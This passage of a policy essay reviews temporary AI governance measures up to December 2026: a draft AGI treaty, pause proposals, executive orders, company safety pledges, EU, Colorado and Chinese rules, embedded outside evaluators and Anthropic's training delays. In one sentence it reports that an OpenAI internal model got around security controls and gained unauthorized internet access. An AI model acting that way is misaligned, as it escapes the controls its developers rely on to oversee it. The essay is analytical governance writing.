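The five-year period starts when AGI is developed, so somebody has to decide when that has happened. The draft leaves this to an expert committee "if necessary", with no rules for choosing its members. Their appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority could approve it. In practice, the United States could choose the people who decide when the five years begin.

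MacAskill's definition also allows a long delay. AI could transform research and warfare while people were still better or cheaper at repairing pipes or caring for small children. Suppose the project's systems can do all its AI research by 2030, but the committee does not find that they meet the full definition until 2036. The deadline would be 2041, 11 years after the systems gained the capability that mattered most. The fixed date of 2045 limits the delay, but an AI project could become dominant long before then.

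The clock should probably start earlier, on a trigger that depends less on judgment. For instance, it could start when AI does a stated share of the project's own research, and inspectors from several founders could check the figure. Any three founders could also have the right to start it by a vote. They might do so too soon, but negotiating too early would do much less harm than negotiating too late.

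In the same series of notes, Forethought summarizes a proposal for an international convention that would meet once AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while countries drafted treaties on the advances ahead. The talks would then happen before AGI had changed the balance of power, or at least nearer to that point. Intelsat's members needed 27 months from the opening of their first conference to agree on a text that covered only satellites, so a one-month convention would require governments to arrive with nearly finished drafts. Forethought is also unsure whether anyone could enforce the pause.

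### What excluded states would do

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat in this period. It sent observers to the 1969 conference and in 1971 set up a rival system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. It could stay out because most of its long-distance calls were domestic and an American telephone satellite did not threaten its survival.

By contrast, a country that expected an AGI project to become a world government might take drastic steps, which Forethought says include stealing the model's weights, neglecting safety to catch up, and attacking data centers. The planned increase in the size of training runs could make such steps more likely, because rivals would see the leading project speed up. MacAskill accepts that the increase would bring AGI sooner because it would give the project a large enough lead to slow down at critical moments, but a rival that was falling behind would have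 no assurance that the project would slow down.

The proposal would reward countries for staying below the training limit. They would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that do not stay below the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

This may be a good offer for small countries, which have no prospect of building AGI themselves, but it looks poor for China. Of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, half is divided equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9% of the project. In return it would have to stop training frontier models, although it is close behind the United States. It could buy a larger share by joining as an ordinary member, but it would not have a founder's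 vote.

The commitment on sovereignty may matter more to Beijing than the money, but it is also the hardest part to believe, because it would have to hold even when the project no longer had anything to fear from China. Letting Chinese inspectors into the project's data centers, or putting some of its computing power on neutral territory, would make the commitment more credible. But either measure would also make it easier for a rival to reach the model's weights, and the founders would have to accept that risk while they were still trying to stay ahead.

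## What has happened to AI's own stopgap measures

MacAskill's treaty is only a draft, but governments and companies have been trying temporary measures for AI since 2023. The best-known proposal that year was an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory complied.

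Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone. In his view, slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was training models then, so this view suited his interests. But the signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, and nobody had the authority to make them.

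The adopted measures were executive orders, company pledges, statutes and administrative rules. One might expect statutes to protect people longest and pledges to fail first.

### An executive order and what outlived it

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden said Congress would still have to legislate. Donald Trump campaigned on repealing the order and revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

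Several parts survived in other forms. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on competitiveness and national security, but it still tested frontier models. California reused the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in a 2025 law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies.

The rules for the government's own use of AI show in more detail what a new administration keeps. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces them to December 2020, when federal agencies first had to list their uses of AI. In 2024 a Biden memorandum added that agencies must tell people when AI affects them, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memorandum, keeping the lists, appeals and human oversight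 but dropping the notice and the right to opt out.

The lists may have lasted because they are useful to the government itself, or because Congress wrote them into law in 2022. A right to appeal is much less useful without notice, since people who do not know that AI was involved have little reason to appeal. A requirement can also stay in force without anyone carrying it out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

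### Pledges meant to last until regulation came

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognize AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. The companies intended the commitments to hold until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed legislation to replace them, and the companies have never formally withdrawn.

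Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This result is better evidence about openness than about security, because a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Outsiders still couldn't rely on that company's promise, because they couldn't check whether it had been kept.

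At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. The frameworks were to set thresholds beyond which the companies would consider a risk intolerable. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By late 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded those 12 documents in 2025 against 65 criteria from other dangerous industries and gave them scores of between 8% and 35%.

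The Seoul pledge produced many documents, but the companies could rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise of this kind. In September 2023 it committed to pausing training, regardless of what other companies did, whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, 29 months later.

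Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Second, governments had done little, and political priorities had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Third, some safeguards for more capable models, such as security against theft by the best-resourced states, were probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors went ahead.

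A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gives a numerical version of this argument. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. The argument is valid, but any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it. If five companies each believe this about themselves, none will stop, even if all five think a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%.

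Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told *TIME* that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

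In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a list of dated safety goals. One goal was to build an automated system at least as good as outside volunteers at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Such goals produce useful work, but missing one does not stop any training.

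The new policy allowed a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Nine months later, the company delayed its next model. It had announced no pause in training during the 29 months when its promise to pause was in force, though it had never declared that the conditions for a pause were met.

### Statutes that changed before they applied

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties for ordinary businesses concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were meant to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

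The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, so companies did not know exactly how to comply. Many member states had also been slow to appoint regulators. The chief executives of dozens of European companies had publicly asked for a two-year halt, and the American government had criticized Europe's technology rules. The Commission first proposed that the duties start some months after the standards were ready, and no later than a set date. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but can arrive before the standards are finished.

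The delay also has a lasting effect, because the act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. Products released during the extra sixteen months can now qualify for the exemption, so the duties will cover fewer systems when they start. The rules for general-purpose models like Claude and ChatGPT had a separate timetable and began to apply on schedule in August 2025.

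As Gaikwad and colleagues note, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed its start to June 2026 after businesses objected, and then replaced it in May 2026, so the original duties never applied to anyone.

California's SB 53 has fared better so far. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them, turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty. But the law lets developers decide how strict their policies are, and a developer may change its policy if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic's decision in February came less than two months after the law took effect.

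### China's Interim Measures

In July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies, led by the internet regulator, issued Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on August 15. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public are responsible for the content and must use lawfully obtained training data. Services that could influence public opinion must also register and undergo a security assessment. The final text was milder than the April draft and, for example, exempted research and internal company use.

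China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services have no end date. An AI law that might have replaced them appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Regulators have instead added to them. In 2024 a standards committee issued detailed instructions for testing training data and models' answers, which later became a national standard. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and that December the regulator proposed another set of interim measures, for AI companions.

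This is what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, and it may end in hardening. "Interim" is a common label for Chinese regulations and often means only that the subject is new. The provisional value-added tax regulations, for example, took effect in 1994, and a permanent law replaced them only in January 2026. The Measures have probably lasted because they give the authorities the control over political content that they wanted anyway, while leaving companies fairly free to develop models. They do not limit how capable a model may become, so a jump in capability would not by itself put much strain on them.

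### The measures of autumn 2026

The newest stopgaps are voluntary and address the speed of development more directly than earlier ones. Several companies introduced them, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. They are only weeks old and too new to judge.

#### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators to check whether it follows its own safety practices. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

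METR had been working inside Anthropic since August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, and took no payment. The team estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but they were unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

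METR soon faced limits on what it could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning behind the conclusions.

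Access did make a difference in one important case. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the claim was less confident in a private version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Without the private version, outsiders would have had only the more reassuring figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By November Anthropic itself said that it met its threshold.

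*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties.

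The objection about authority seems the strongest. A bank that expelled its supervisors would be breaking the law, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and suffer only bad publicity. METR contradicted the company's public report, which is some evidence that it is not too close to Anthropic, but one disagreement over a cautious estimate is a fairly mild test. It would be a harder test if METR advised against releasing a valuable model shortly before its launch.

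Other companies have begun to copy the practice. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to reports.

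#### What Anthropic is holding back

News reports have sometimes treated different restraints as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to a model's release, but the six weeks apply to the pretraining of the next generation. The pause on releases is separate and has no date.

| Restraint | What Anthropic will not do | When it ends |
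|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | start training its next generation of models | in January, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress |
| Release pause | release new frontier models generally | when its programs for detecting misuse are good enough |
| 14-day wait | use a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training, though the wait may grow longer |

Anthropic alone decides whether the first two conditions are met, and it has not published a test for either. Its stated reasons for the delay, better security and alignment, are plausible. According to the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident prompted the delay. One reader of that post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training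 anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

Outsiders cannot rule this out, but other steps are harder to fake. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now moving too, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The company has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

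The delay may set Anthropic back less in capability than in time. If training methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a run that starts in January would get about 1.3 times as much out of the same chips as one that started six weeks earlier, in November. The company would still lose six weeks of selling the finished model, which matters when its rivals are so close behind.

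Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, the Associated Press reports, and its shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement eleven days later. That is only one morning of trading, and other news in the essay may have affected the price. Skeptics see a commercial motive in this kind of timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public.

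OpenAI's delay, by contrast, followed an incident. In September it postponed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. An incident like this gives a company a clear reason to stop and a specific problem to fix before it resumes. A company that delays as a precaution acts earlier, but has to defend its decision without pointing to any harm.

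#### A wait before AI improves AI

The 14-day wait applies to any model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and wants the law to set a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

How much a wait slows a company depends on how often new models arrive. The table shows the share of time a company could not use its newest model for capabilities research.

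| Time between frontier models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 90 days | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| 30 days | 47% | 100% | 100% |

At 100%, the company always does its research with a model at least one generation old. It still makes progress with that model, but the feedback from each model to the next, which drives recursive self-improvement, becomes slower.

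A fixed wait of this kind becomes stricter during a capability jump without anyone having to revise it, because it takes up a larger share of the time between models as they arrive more often. This gives it an advantage over a fixed compute cap, which loosens as progress speeds up.

The weak point is deciding which models count. A developer that improves one model in many small steps might never produce a model that clearly advances the frontier. Under the voluntary version, Anthropic decides which models count. A law would need a regulator with a test, and perhaps a rule that adds up small improvements since the last wait.

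Amodei also wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research, because it rewards developers for making their models safer. The proposal resembles the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues and depends on the same immature tests.

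Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei argues that Anthropic's example pulls other companies toward better practices, and that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that racing to stay in the lead also pulls those companies toward superintelligence. The spread of embedded evaluators supports Amodei's claim that other companies follow Anthropic's example. But nobody has yet matched the 14-day wait, and Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its latest gains a day before Amodei's essay appeared.

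### The bills that would replace voluntary steps

As late as 2025, Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws. Amodei says nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have burdened companies without preventing much harm. He changed his position in June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage frontier models could do to computer security. He wanted outside experts to test models under a legal mandate and the government to be able to block dangerous ones, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

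By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
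- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic had circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates criticized it as weaker than the leading bill already in Congress, partly because it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. In November Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

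This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again. Democrats won the House in November after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centers. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A bill would still have to pass the Senate and be signed by a president who has rejected the industry's calls for regulation. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in mid-2027, most of it would not take effect until around the end of 2028, so the voluntary measures would have to last at least two more years.

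### Whether legal form decides how long a protection lasts

| Measure | Form | What tested it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order (2023) | executive order | a new president | revoked within 15 months, though parts survive elsewhere |
| White House commitments (2023) | pledge | no enforcement | never withdrawn, but an average score of 53% |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | pledge | a deadline, then competition | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks by late 2025, and some have since loosened theirs |
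| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | pledge | competition, politics and unclear tests | dropped after 29 months |
| EU high-risk duties (2024) | statute | late standards and lobbying | postponed by 16 months before they applied |
| Colorado's AI law (2024) | statute | business opposition | replaced before it applied |
| China's Interim Measures (2023) | administrative rules | no serious challenge | in force and growing |

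Legal form has not determined how long each measure protected people. The two statutes have the strongest legal form, but their main duties have not yet protected anyone. China's rules, which a handful of government departments issued and could withdraw, have been in force for more than three years. Anthropic's promise lasted about twice as long as Biden's order, although the order was legally binding.

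Legal form affects who has to agree to a change. Trump ended the order with a signature, and Anthropic dropped its promise by publishing a new document. To postpone the high-risk duties, the European Commission had to make a public proposal and get Parliament and the member states to accept it. That took months, much longer than a company under competitive pressure needs to abandon a pledge, and opponents could argue against the proposal. The duties were delayed but stayed in the law.

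But a slow procedure does not protect a rule from opponents who have enough support to get through it. Businesses that disliked the European and Colorado duties had enough support to win a vote, and winning was easier before the duties began because nobody yet relied on them. The rules that survived are mostly ones that a powerful body finds useful and easy to carry out. The Chinese authorities want control over content, and American agencies can use lists of their own software. By contrast, the right to be told about AI mainly benefits people with little influence over the next memorandum.

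Seven cases chosen for their prominence cannot establish a general rule, and China's political system is too different from the others for a direct comparison. A statute might last much longer if it had an active regulator and companies had already paid to comply. Europe's rules for general-purpose models could become such a case, since the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026.

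### What made the measures change

Elections and party politics explain the end of Biden's order better than technology does. Trump had promised to revoke it, and his administration later removed the notice requirement for federal AI as part of the same policy change. In Europe and Colorado, the main causes were lobbying and unprepared officials. The high-risk duties concern fairly ordinary software, and no sudden advance in AI had made them unworkable.

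Competition is the main explanation for the weaker pledges. OpenAI's clause refers directly to what rivals release, and Kaplan cited competitors' progress as a reason for dropping the promise to pause. Rising capability also contributed to Anthropic's decision. Its models had come close enough to the danger thresholds that unclear test results mattered, which would not have been the case in 2023.

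Capability jumps have more often led people to create measures than to abandon them. China drafted its rules within five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. European legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to an act whose first draft had none. Claude Mythos Preview led Amodei to ask for binding tests, and the acceleration of summer 2026 led to the evaluators, the delay and the wait. The Trump administration began by removing AI rules but moved toward a larger role for government in a 2026 executive order.

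This pattern is less reassuring than it sounds, because almost none of the earlier measures limited what developers could train. A reporting duty or registration system can survive a jump in capability simply because it doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Anthropic's promise to pause was the main exception, and the company withdrew that promise before having to stop a training run. The delay that ends in January will be a better test. If a rival releases a much stronger model before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough while it is falling behind.
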